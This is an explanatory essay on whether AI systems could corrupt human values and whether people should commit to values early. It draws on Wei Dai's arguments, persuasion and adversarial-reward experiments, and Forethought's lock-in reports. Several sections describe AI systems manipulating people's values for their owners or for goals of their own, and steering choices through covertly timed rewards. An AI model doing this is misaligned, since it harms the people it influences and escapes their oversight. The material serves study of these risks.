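# AI manipulation of human values and the case for committing to values early

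## What values are, how they change, and what committing to them means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose much of what people read and watch, and a growing number of people talk with them every day. These systems may change what people care about in ways they would not have wanted. If that influence is about to grow, should people commit to their values first?

Early value commitment means binding oneself, institutions or AI systems to present values before the expected AI influence arrives. Supporters fear that if people wait, AI systems will have manipulated them by the time they choose their values. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that does not work by appealing fairly to a person's reasons, though philosophers disagree about how it does work. Opponents answer that present values contain mistakes, which a binding commitment would preserve. The strength of each case depends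 on what counts as a value, which changes in values are bad, and how tightly a commitment binds.

### Values, preferences and beliefs

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge options. Suppose Anna is choosing between a beef stew and a lentil curry on a menu. Her concern that animals should not suffer is a value, because she cares about it for its own sake. She also believes that the restaurant buys from a farm that treats its cattle well, and this belief is true or false regardless of what she wants. Her desire for the stew tonight is a passing preference. Her wish that she liked beef less is a meta-preference, which is a preference about her own preferences.

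A person's beliefs and preferences can change while their values stay the same. If a friend tells Anna that the farm is notorious for cruelty, she will order the curry. Her belief and her preference have changed, but she still holds the value that made the news matter to her. If she hears similar news five years later and shrugs, the value itself has changed.

Learning something can also change a value directly. A visit to a slaughterhouse might give Anna facts to weigh by the values she already has. It might instead shock her into caring about animals for the first time or, if she already cared, harden her until she stops. So an AI system that told people only the truth could still change their values, and the change would not be good just because what it told them was accurate.

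Some economists have doubted that deep change of this kind occurs. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's basic tastes stay fixed and only their information and circumstances vary. On their account, a man who stops wearing last decade's jackets has not acquired a new taste, because he always wanted social distinction and the old jackets no longer provide it. The approach covers a surprising range of cases, including addiction. But a model with fixed tastes can fit someone's behaviour without describing what went on in their mind, and it is hard to see which fixed taste would explain Anna's shrug.

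Philosophers and economists usually define preferences more narrowly than everyday speech does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective ranking of one thing above another. For the study of AI, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) proposes a much wider definition, which counts any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. This includes habits and emotional reactions, which is useful because software can influence these without a person noticing. Values are then a small subset of a person's preferences, the ones her justifications end with.

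Behaviour alone does not reveal that part. Anna's order of stew is equally consistent with her caring little about cattle and with her caring a great deal but giving in to her appetite. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result from 2018 by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that an observer who sees only what an agent does cannot work out both what the agent prefers and how rational it is without normative assumptions about how the agent ought to choose. This is a difficulty for early commitment, because committing a machine to human values requires identifying those values first. Current recommender systems, which pick songs, videos or posts for a user, do not avoid the problem. They learn mostly from what users do, because their designers found that users' own ratings predicted behaviour less well. Such a system is likely to learn more about Anna's appetite than about her concern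 for animals.

Meta-preferences matter because people do not endorse everything they want. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the example of an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt as saying that this addict can meaningfully describe the craving as "a force other than his own". People also have wishes about how their preferences form, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences and which count as meta-preferences in the wide sense of the word. For example, Anna might be content to lose her taste for beef after reading about farming, but resent losing it to an advertisement designed to escape her notice, even though she would end up with the same taste.

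A person's idealized values are the ones she would hold after reflecting under ideal conditions, with full information, no pressure, and enough time. Treating these as her real values is difficult because someone has to choose the conditions. Franklin and colleagues point out that the demand for calm, well-informed reflection is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Meta-preferences also don't automatically override other preferences. For example, a faint wish to be a different sort of person does not outweigh something the person wants very strongly.

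### Drift, corruption and endorsed change

Value drift is change in values over time that nobody chose, whether good or bad. If Anna moves to a cattle town, makes friends there and finds after ten years that animal suffering no longer troubles her, her values have drifted. *Value drift*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, also applies the term to AI systems, since a system may start to interpret its goals differently as it learns.

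Value corruption is change that the person would reject by a standard she has reason to trust. Endorsed change passes such a standard. Drift describes how a change came about, while "corrupt" and "endorsed" evaluate the change, so either can occur with or without drift. Anna's drift over ten years in the cattle town may have corrupted her values, or it may have rid her of a sentimentality she would be glad to lose. If a firm set out to make her indifferent to cattle and succeeded, against the values she held, it would have corrupted her values without drift, because the firm chose the change.

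The definitions leave open which standard to trust, and the obvious candidates fail. If the standard were Anna's first-order values before the change, nearly every change would count as corruption, because caring less about something looks like a loss to anyone who still cares about it. If it were her values afterwards, almost no change would count, even one brought about by a skilful manipulator. A usable standard has to come from somewhere else, and philosophers disagree about whether moral truth could supply it.

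### Moral realism and anti-realism

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes; anti-realism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) starts with a weaker definition, that moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true, and notes that some accounts add independence from human thought. That independence is what matters in disputes about changing values. On the realist view, according to Dancy's *Moral realism* (2011), people can no more make an action right by agreeing that it is right than they can make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides anti-realists into three groups. Noncognitivists think that a sentence such as "stealing is wrong" does not make a claim that could be true or false; on one early version, it only expresses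 disapproval. Error theorists think that such sentences do make claims, but that the claims are never true because there is no wrongness in the world. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think that these depend on us, as a diamond's price, unlike its chemical composition, depends on what people think it is worth.

Moral realists hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, so they can call a change in values a mistake even when everyone who underwent it is happy with it. If cruelty to animals is in fact wrong, and AI systems talked a whole society out of its concern for animals, that society would have lost sight of a moral truth. But the values people hold now may also be mistaken, and Dancy adds that careful and honest thought does not guarantee the right answer. A realist who wants to fix present values in place therefore still has to argue that they are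 close enough to the truth to justify doing so.

Anti-realists who want to say that values have been corrupted need a standard other than objective moral truth. On the simplest non-objectivist view, if everybody's attitudes shifted, the moral facts would shift with them, much as a diamond would lose its price if everyone came to think it worthless. The new attitudes therefore could not be mistaken. Anti-realists have to find a standard in people themselves, such as their meta-preferences or some version of their idealized values, and explain why it deserves trust if AI systems can influence it too. Realists face part of the same task, because much of what people value is not moral. Someone who loves her grandparents' language and would hate to stop loving it has something to lose, though moral truth may have little bearing on it.

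### Four degrees of commitment

Commitments to values differ in whom they bind and in what it would take to undo them. A personal resolution is the weakest kind. If Anna vows never to eat meat again, she binds only herself and can release herself by changing her mind. She can make the vow harder to break by telling her friends or staking money on it, but she can still choose to break it. A resolution can therefore help her resist passing appetites, but it does little to prevent a change in values, since the person whose values have changed decides whether to keep it. Technology might remove this weakness. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a future in which people can edit their own minds precisely, and in which a religious zealot might choose certainty that no later evidence could shake. Some preferences would be self-preserving once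 adopted, such as the wish to obey a particular teacher and to go on having that wish.

An entrenched institution binds people other than its founders, including people not yet born. Constitutions do this with clauses that make amendment harder than ordinary lawmaking, or prohibit it. Amending the United States Constitution requires a proposal from two-thirds of both houses of Congress, or from a convention requested by two-thirds of the state legislatures, and then ratification by three-quarters of the states. Germany's Basic Law prohibits amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity.

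Even clauses of that kind can lose their force. A later generation can replace the whole constitution, judges can reinterpret the old words, and an invasion or a revolution can abolish the text. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) lists what has destabilised states in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Written rules also record only some of what their authors wanted, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a recent invention has created. Above all, entrenchment has always relied on human officials, whose values change like everyone else's.

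Developers can also write values into an AI system's goals, which binds the system directly and the people who depend on its work indirectly. The AI company Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models partly on a published description of the character it wants them to have. In that description, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that by "good values" they do not mean a fixed set of correct ones. They expect to revise the text and accept that parts of it may look "deeply wrong in retrospect". A few hard constraints are firmer, and Claude is to keep to them even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise.

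In this case the developer, but not users, can undo the commitment by rewriting the document and retraining the model. Revision also depends on the model not resisting it, so Askell and colleagues ask Claude, during the current period of development, to rank not undermining human oversight above its broader ethical principles. They reason that training is imperfect, and a model may turn out to have harmful values that people need to find and correct. The commitment might also weaken without anyone revising it. Forethought notes that humans seem to store their values across many heuristics and intuitions rather than in a separate list. If AI systems do the same, learning new things could occasionally shift what they value.

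Lock-in is commitment that is practically impossible to reverse. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* describes the most sweeping version, in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future. Forethought's 2025 essay describes one way this could happen, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. A dominant power gives an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and makes sure that every police and military machine obeys that constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions have not drifted. Americans who disagree about their constitution have to interpret a text, but people under this regime could put their questions to something like the founders themselves. If it could be built, the arrangement would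 bind everyone under it and all their descendants, who could repeal it only by means the constitution itself provided.

"Impossible to reverse" is hard to define. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord speaks of lock-in when key aspects of a civilization's future become almost impossible to change. This leaves open who must be unable to change them. A ruler who could abandon his ideology tomorrow, but never will, has locked it in for all practical purposes. Forethought therefore defines the lock-in of values by probabilities. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. This definition covers the stubborn ruler, but, as Forethought acknowledges, it also groups a society that rashly froze its first guess with one that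 has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, although it remains open to doing so. The difference matters greatly to the dispute over early commitment, because only the rash society has thrown away its means of correcting a mistake.

A commitment's firmness is also distinct from its content. Forethought suggests it might be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A constitution designed this way could be as hard to overturn as any other and still leave most questions of value open. It would fix the procedure for answering them, which the people who wrote it would have to get right.

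A society also doesn't have to choose its degree of commitment once and for all. Forethought describes rulers who at first secure only enough stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to extend it to several hundred years as they grow more confident in their values. In this way, values could become locked in without any clear moment when it happened.

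## How AI could corrupt what people value

AI systems might corrupt people's values while trying to help them, and people might use AI systems to corrupt one another's values on purpose. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design of digital money, described both dangers in 2018. He thought AI safety researchers were neglecting these dangers because many tried to make machines safe while assuming that the people in charge of the machines were already safe. His argument against that assumption starts with two weaknesses of machine learning, in which developers train a system on examples instead of writing rules for it.

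### Distributional shift and adversarial examples

A distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system learned in and those it has to work in. A program trained to recognise road signs from photographs taken in Arizona may fail badly in a Norwegian winter, when snow covers half the signs, and it may give wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a system gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94.78% on ordinary test pictures to zero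 once an attacker could shift each colour value in each pixel by up to 8 parts in 255.

Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of such weaknesses. People's moral instincts formed in a narrow range of circumstances, and he gave an example well outside that range. A player discovers that a game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. She has to decide whether she may switch the game off, whether it helps to save it first if she never means to resume it, and whether it matters that identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Leaving it running forever isn't a safe choice either, because if switching it off would have been fine, she is wasting resources that could do good elsewhere.

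### Corruption by well-meaning AI

An AI system that sincerely serves its users could still give them so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development cannot keep up. Someone who has only had to be decent to neighbours and colleagues might become the sole ruler of a virtual world with millions of inhabitants. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list he published in November 2025, Dai adds that such power might reveal a person's true nature rather than corrupt it. Committing early to present values might keep power from replacing them with worse ones, but it would also preserve any faults that power would only have revealed.

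AI systems could also invent options that some parts of our motivation cannot resist, with a stronger pull than video games and social media already have on some people. Anna might still believe that she should spend her evenings with her friends, yet spend every one of them with a machine. Like Frankfurt's addict, she would be acting against her values, which would not yet have changed. They may change later if she gradually stops minding how she spends her evenings.

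Even trying to find out what people want could do harm. Suppose Anna asks an assistant to design the life she would like best. It describes possible lives, notes how she reacts, and keeps the descriptions that please her most. Some please her because the life would suit her, and others because of an error in her judgement. The more lives the assistant tries, and the more they differ from anything she has known, the more likely it is that her favourite appeals to her because of such an error. The assistant would then have unintentionally found an adversarial example for Anna's values, using much the same kind of search as an attacker.

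Moral arguments carry a similar risk. If Anna asks whether animal suffering matters at all, an assistant that looks for reasoning she finds convincing may find an argument that is wrong but whose flaws she cannot see.

Dai grants that people would invent new addictions and disruptive technologies without AI, but he worries that AI may speed up invention much more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle what we invent. In a companion piece, he suggests a possible reason based on a ranking of problems from the theory of computation. The higher a problem ranks, the harder its answers are to find and check. AI might mainly speed up work on problems near the bottom, while philosophical problems might lie near the top or outside the ranking. Nobody has shown where philosophy belongs in it, and Dai allows that we may simply not know how to put philosophical questions in a form machines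 could work on.

One reader replied that an AI system aligned with Anna would share her wish not to have her values corrupted and, being much cleverer than she is, would foresee the danger. Dai answered that many users lack that wish or have it only faintly, and that under some designs their AI systems would care no more about it than they do. Even a careful system would need to ask Anna about choices so unfamiliar that it can't tell what she would want, and explaining such a choice could itself change her values. If the system is too cautious to ask, it will do nothing or settle for poor options that seem safe.

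Dai concludes in his companion piece that AI designers have an obligation not to assume that humans are safe. They also have an opportunity to use AI to strengthen people's existing safeguards, such as moral reflection, or to hand some decisions to systems built to be safer than people. He also sketches a design in which an AI system's ultimate goal depends on what idealized humans would conclude, for example simulated people in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where nobody can manipulate them. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the system would learn from actual people in the meantime. If those people became corrupted, the system might eventually be able to stop relying on them.

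Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said that he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealized people reasoning about it from afar. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that idealized people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement, and Shah accepted this.

### Deliberate corruption and the attacker's advantage

Dai expects a world with many AI systems, some pursuing their own goals and others serving particular owners. The owners would have a strong incentive to use their systems to change other people's values for the owners' benefit, even when the victims lose more than the owners gain. An AI system with unusual goals of its own would have the same incentive, and if it talked to enough people every day, it could change their values without seizing power.

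He thinks the attacker has an advantage because an attacker can measure success. If a beef producers' association wants Anna to stop caring about cattle, its AI system can check whether she says she no longer cares or has started buying beef. Because these results are easy to check, the system can try many approaches and learn which ones work. It may not need much knowledge of psychology to begin with. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 233 people, which found that an AI system with a simple manipulative objective could sway decisions as effectively as one that used established psychological strategies.

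An AI system defending Anna has no comparable test. Suppose she reads a moving essay about the hardships of cattle farmers and then cares less about cattle. A friend might have written the essay to tell her something true and important, or the association's system might have written the same words to wear her down. Her change of mind looks the same either way, so the defending system cannot learn to protect her by watching for such changes. It could block all outside messages, including those from other humans, who may be repeating what an AI system told them, but Dai thinks this would badly damage her moral development.

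This argument shows that defence is harder to train, but not how much harder. In 2018 Dai spoke only of an "apparent" asymmetry. In his 2025 list, he treats offence as likely to have the advantage in AI risk more generally, and takes this as a reason to expect less from efforts to speed up defensive technology.

Dai also thinks some people can protect their values more easily than others. Someone who wants only to maximize the glory of his god can tell his AI system to block any message that might change his values, since he does not think they need improving. Dai can't give that instruction, because he is morally uncertain and wants to hear arguments that might correct him. He pairs simple values with certainty, but the protection in this example comes mostly from certainty. A person with intricate values could protect them in the same way if he were sure of them. The contest would therefore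 favour people who no longer question their values, whether or not those values are good.

Another participant in the discussion asked why the corruption of values deserved special attention when competing AI systems could harm people in many other ways. Dai replied that very capable AI systems might settle most of their conflicts by cooperating, perhaps by merging into a single system on agreed terms. But the terms would depend on how strong each side was beforehand, and people with complex values and moral doubts would enter negotiations already weakened.

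People with good intentions might still use AI to manipulate others' values. Dai said that he would not want to corrupt anyone who roughly shared his moral outlook, but that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same to him. Many people with opposite convictions could use the same reasoning to justify manipulation.

### Engineered environments

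An engineered environment can change people's values without anyone making an argument. Suppose Anna joins a cooking app to find vegetarian recipes, and its software chooses what she sees to keep her there as long as possible. The software detects that she stays longer when people respond to her posts, and that photographs of meat draw the most responses from the users it can show them to. When she posts a picture of a roast she made for her father, it gets more attention than a month of her lentil posts. She posts more roasts and makes friends who barbecue. Two years later, she no longer sees what used to bother her about eating beef. Nobody has told her anything false or tried to persuade her, and the software's designers may never have considered the ethics of eating meat.

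Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested part of this mechanism. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward or a sad face if it did not. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would give a reward if chosen. The program was designed to make people prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not simply assign more to the one it favoured.

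The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. The program practised against this imitation, then played against 157 people recruited online, who chose the target square 70% of the time. If equal rewards had produced equal choices, the figure would have been 50%. In simulations, the program mainly worked by assigning rewards to the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

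The method also worked in a test of people's ability to hold back a response and in a social exchange game. In the exchange game, Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the program to bring about fair outcomes instead of unfair ones, so the technique is neutral. In the announcement by CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The experiment with the squares measured choices in a short game. It shows that well-timed rewards can steer behaviour while the reward totals look even-handed, but nobody came to care about the left-hand square for its own sake. It did not test the later part of Anna's story, in which new habits and new friends wear away a value.

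It may be possible to detect steering of this kind. In *Attractor Inversion*, presented in 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues state that no practical method existed for telling whether a schedule of rewards was covertly steering its users, and they propose one. An auditor fits a very small neural network to each user's choices, estimates the tendency the user settles into when no reward comes, and flags anyone whose tendency has moved outside the natural range. George and colleagues also report that people's prior tendencies partly predicted who would be susceptible, and that 36% of their subjects resisted. The method gives a defender something to measure in a simple game. Applying it to values would require knowing how people's values change when nobody is steering them, and such people may be hard to find if nearly everyone uses the same few platforms.

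### How far people resemble machines

Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick value judgements to be badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. But people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, which should help them notice a bad input.

Experiments on vision give him some support. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people briefly saw images that researchers had altered to fool neural networks. When both available answers were wrong, the alterations pushed people towards the one the researchers intended. The effect was statistically significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. The quick answers may simply have been the confident ones, though, so this doesn't cleanly test whether reflection protects people.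 A later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that such alterations affect people, though far less than they affect machines.

Dai answered that reasoning probably has adversarial examples too, in the form of extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. With enough time and friendly company, people may eventually reason their way to the right judgement, but perhaps only the few who are especially good at it, and even they may make many mistakes on the way. Another participant trusted instinct more than reflection, because mass killing can follow from a grand theory yet still feel repugnant. Dai came to think that intuition and reasoning check each other, because people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails when a person's wish to believe something sways both, or when the person is confident enough in one to override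 the other. He thinks it often protects people from human persuaders, though not always, as Nazism and cults show, and he doubts that it would hold against a much more powerful search for weaknesses.

On balance, Shah agreed that such arguments probably exist. But he thought it still mattered that explicit reasoning has worked well for people in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in, whereas image networks fail on pictures almost identical to those they were trained on.

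Christiano asked what the comparison added. He already accepted that people sometimes behave badly by standards they would endorse on reflection. But the remedies for this seemed to him quite different from the remedies for flaws in machine learning, so he saw little use in stressing the parallel. Dai replied that the comparison had changed his view of how common the failures are. He had thought of them as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now suspected that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly almost everywhere around it.

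Image networks do seem to be like that. Salvatore and colleagues used small pictures made of 3,072 numbers each, so the pictures can vary in 3,072 independent ways, or dimensions. Photographs of any one kind of object vary in only about 20. Yet the images that a standard network confidently classifies as, for example, cats vary in about 3,060, and many of them look like noise to a person. Because these "cat" images vary in nearly every dimension, a picture of a dog is always close to one of them, and a tiny change is enough to make the network classify it as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples exist.

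Human vision apparently does not work this way. Salvatore and colleagues observe that, after a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. If Dai's comparison is valuable mainly because it implies that failures lie all around us, the best evidence about people, which concerns vision, counts against it. Values might still be more fragile than vision, because mistakes about them can be harder to notice. A person who misjudges a step falls and learns from it, but she may never find out that she misjudged what she owes to conscious creatures in a game. No experiment described here shows whether people's values are as fragile as a network's categories.

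A commenter raised the more basic question of whether a person's values can be mistaken at all. An image classifier is wrong when it calls a panda something else, because the animal really is a panda. But a person's values are the standard by which we judge what is good for her, so if Anna's values ranked two utterly alien situations at random, it is unclear what would make the ranking wrong. The commenter expected to feel indifferent between two such situations, and thought that being persuaded to prefer one would be more a change of beliefs than of values.

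Dai had no formal answer. He said that our values probably make sense only in a limited range of situations, and that it seems wrong to treat whatever they imply outside that range as what a person really wants. Values learned in childhood, or backed by a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, and a random extrapolation seems closer to the value caused by the cosmic ray. Philosophical reasoning might show how to extend the less arbitrary values to new situations, or whether an objective morality covers those situations.

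Dai also conceded to the commenter that people apply their values to a mental picture of a situation, so when a situation is too alien, the picture may fail before the values do. He suggested that many ineffective charities exploit this weakness by appealing to the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does. Donors to such charities have good values but mistaken beliefs about what their donations achieve. Some of what looks like value corruption may therefore be deception about facts, which is easier to define and, in principle, to correct. But it can't all be deception, because Anna could lose her concern for cattle while knowing everything about how farms treat them. To call that loss corruption, Dai needs a standard outside her current values, and his appeal to what seems less arbitrary only begins to provide one.

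Another reader argued that if people can never recognise the situations in which their values misfire, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, they are already immune, as would be an AI system that modelled them accurately. But people can recognise these situations too late. Anna might accept an argument in January, sign away her savings because of it in February, and realise only in March that it was a trick. A defence that delayed her signing by two months would be worth having.

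### How large the danger is

In an exchange with Christiano, Dai estimated that well-motivated AI corrupting human values is about as great an existential risk (a threat to destroy humanity's long-term prospects) as badly motivated AI. He put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrives within 20 "subjective years", but added that he was not sure how to argue for the estimate to Christiano. Christiano thought that work on value corruption would have roughly a tenth of the impact of work on making AI systems try to do what people want.

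Christiano outlined how an argument for concern might go. The values people act on may depend heavily on their surroundings, and may hold steady under the kinds of change that occur in nature but not under new kinds. In that case, the changes of a single generation might halve the value of the future. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that AI would speed up such changes far more than it sped up our understanding of how to prevent them. If so, it would matter a great deal how well people understood the problem when advanced AI arrived, and they might realistically come to understand it much better than they do now. Several of these claims have to be true together, which makes the overall argument less likely to hold.

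His own doubts were mostly practical. He thought that people who cared about the problem, and whose AI systems did what they wanted, already had a fair idea of how to protect themselves. They could let their AI systems handle competition and consumption, and do their reflecting at a distance from both. He believed the greater obstacle was that most people do not care whether their values drift, and that research would do little about this.

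Dai found this hard to reconcile with a low estimate of the danger, because the losses should be large if most people take no care over how their values change. He asked whether Christiano thought the losses would be large but almost impossible to prevent, or held an anti-realist view on which a change that nobody minds is not a loss.

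## The closing-window argument for committing early

If AI systems are going to corrupt people's values, and the people affected will not mind, anyone who cares about present values has a reason to act beforehand. The closing-window argument turns this thought into a case for early value commitment:

1. AI systems will come to have a strong influence on what people value.
2. Much of the change they cause will be corruption.
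3. People whose values have changed in this way will neither notice the corruption nor wish to reverse it.
4. Committing to present values now is feasible, and the commitment would hold.
5. Committing costs less than the corruption that people should otherwise expect.

The conclusion is that people should commit to values before AI influence grows. This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Different writers defend different premises, and several of them reject the conclusion.

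### Who holds which premise

Dai thinks AI influence will grow strong. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) opens with Dai's forecast of a system that lets anyone enter a conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, then returns the arguments most likely to convince that audience. Dai expects that nobody will then be able to join a discussion without putting their values at risk. Kokotajlo labels his own essay speculation. The experiments with AI persuaders and timed rewards described above measured people's choices, so they only partly support the claim that AI will strongly influence people's values.

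The claim that AI will change values for the worse needs separate support. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change, but it does not claim that most of the changes will be illegitimate. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested that they might be, because some values spread more easily than others and which ones spread depends partly on technology. The commenter argued that people may have been lucky so far, since thinking and arguing have tended to favour reasonable values, and that nothing guarantees this will continue when the technology changes. Kokotajlo replied that he saw no clear reason to expect the values that spread most easily to be good even without such a change. Both would need a standard for judging the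 resulting values before they could call the change corruption.

The same commenter thought people should treat changes in values as potentially irreversible, because those who come later would have no interest in reversing them. Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who has written essays on aligning very capable AI, describes how this could happen to a whole society. At each step, most people approve of the next small change, even after reflection. After enough steps, the society has values that the people at the start would have rejected completely.

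This is plausible when the lost value was the reason to object. Once Anna stops caring about cattle, their suffering gives her no motive to want her concern back. But she may still have the meta-preference that advertisers should not change her tastes without her knowledge, and she could find out from old messages that they did. So the third premise holds only if AI influence also weakens people's meta-preferences or hides its own traces.

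The danger is large only if all three of these premises are true. In a separate exchange with Dai, a sceptic estimated very roughly that failure to make AI systems do what people want was a hundred times as likely as AI persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe. Dai put the ratio at between one and five. The sceptic reasoned that persuasion would cause such a catastrophe only if people chose to use AI this way, defences failed or went unused, and the damage was enough to ruin humanity's long-term future.

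A reader who replied to Dearnaley came closest to defending the conclusion. This reader wanted values locked in as soon as superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) arrives, and predicted that a well-aligned system would do this unprompted. Manipulation played little part in the reader's argument, which was that learning facts should never change what a rational person cares about for its own sake, so any such change is almost certainly bad. On this view, someone who stops despising a race after meeting some of its members has corrected a belief, and wanted people to flourish all along.

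Dearnaley answered that people do not guard their basic wants in this way. Users of the weight-loss drug Ozempic pay to weaken their hunger, and many Christians want to become better Christians, which involves changing some of what they want. A freeze would frustrate these meta-preferences. He also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the human values to freeze from those to leave free.

### How a commitment could hold

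The feasibility premise has the most detailed support. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2023 Forethought report, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed specification of values without losing any of it, and that institutions built from AGI systems could pursue those values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Storage is the easy part, because many computers can hold the same data. If random faults damage a few copies, most copies remain correct, and the chance that faults alter the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. With copies spread around the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. Instead of its founders, the institution might consult an emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases.

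Keeping the AI systems faithful is harder, because they have to learn in order to act, and learning may shift their goals. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each one the relevant facts and arguments in a different order, and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts depend on the order, something other than the original values is affecting them. Supervising systems could also watch for changes in another system's goals without reading the argument that caused them.

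An institution that feared drift enough could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments, or halt progress in philosophy. Forethought notes that even an incoherent set of values might last this way, since nobody would do the thinking that would expose the incoherence.

The report claims that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, although they think stability plausibly would not require this in practice. The institution would need to solve only an easier version of the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), because human-level AI is enough and no competitors would force it to hurry. Forethought considers its arguments about storage and defence solid, but is somewhat less certain that AI systems would stay faithful.

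So the report supports the claim that lasting commitment will become possible, which is weaker than the fourth premise. Someone who wants to commit today has only vows, constitutions and the training of current AI models, all of which people can undo.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

Committing to values early resembles what Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster, a social theorist, made the story the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses foresaw that he would want something he had good reason to reject, so he made sure in advance that he couldn't get it.

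Ulysses's case was easier in several ways. He knew what the danger was and roughly where he would meet it. The song would change what he wanted only briefly, and once the ship had passed, the crew would untie him and he would be glad of the ropes. If Anna binds herself to her present concern for animals and then loses that concern permanently, she may never be glad she bound herself. Ulysses also restrained only himself, whereas constitutions mostly restrain other people, as Elster later emphasised.

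*Choosing for Changing Selves I*, an essay on a Cardiff University blog, shows what is difficult about Anna's position. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella weighs the chance of rain against how much she minds getting wet. She can't decide whether to adopt a child or emigrate in the same way, because her values may change over time and it is unclear whether she should go by her present or her future ones.

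The closing-window argument gives all the authority to present values. Its supporters therefore have to show that the later values would be corrupt, not merely different. Otherwise, how we describe an early commitment depends on which self's values we favor. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Value learners and wireheading* observed that we call this sort of self-binding "forward thinking" when we approve of the earlier self's values and "self-sabotage" when we do not.

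Ulysses also blocked his crew's ears with wax, because the ropes would have been useless if the crew had heard the song. The officials of a human institution are in the crew's position, and AI systems can talk to them as easily as to anyone else. Forethought's fresh copies and shielded supervisors would serve as the wax. But like wax, they would also keep out warnings that the institution is on the wrong course.

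### A model of waiting

Whether to commit early depends on how the risk of corruption compares with what people would learn by waiting. A simple model makes the comparison explicit. Let committing to present values now be worth 1. If people wait *t* years and avoid corruption, moral learning adds *g* each year to the worth of the values they eventually commit to, which comes to 1 + *gt*. In each year there is a probability *h* that their values become corrupt. Corruption is permanent, as the third premise implies, and a corrupted outcome is worth *c*, which is less than 1. The expected worth of waiting is then:

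V(t) = (1 − h)^t (1 + gt) + (1 − (1 − h)^t) c

The probability of getting through all *t* years without corruption is (1 − h)^t. Suppose *g* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.3. People who wait 20 years without becoming corrupted get an outcome worth 1.4. The table shows how the yearly risk affects the decision.

| Yearly risk of corruption (*h*) | Chance of avoiding corruption for 20 years | Expected worth of waiting 20 years | Best length of wait |
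|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 1.20 | about 64 years |
| 2% | 67% | 1.03 | about 14 years |
| 3% | 54% | 0.90 | none |
| 5% | 36% | 0.69 | none |

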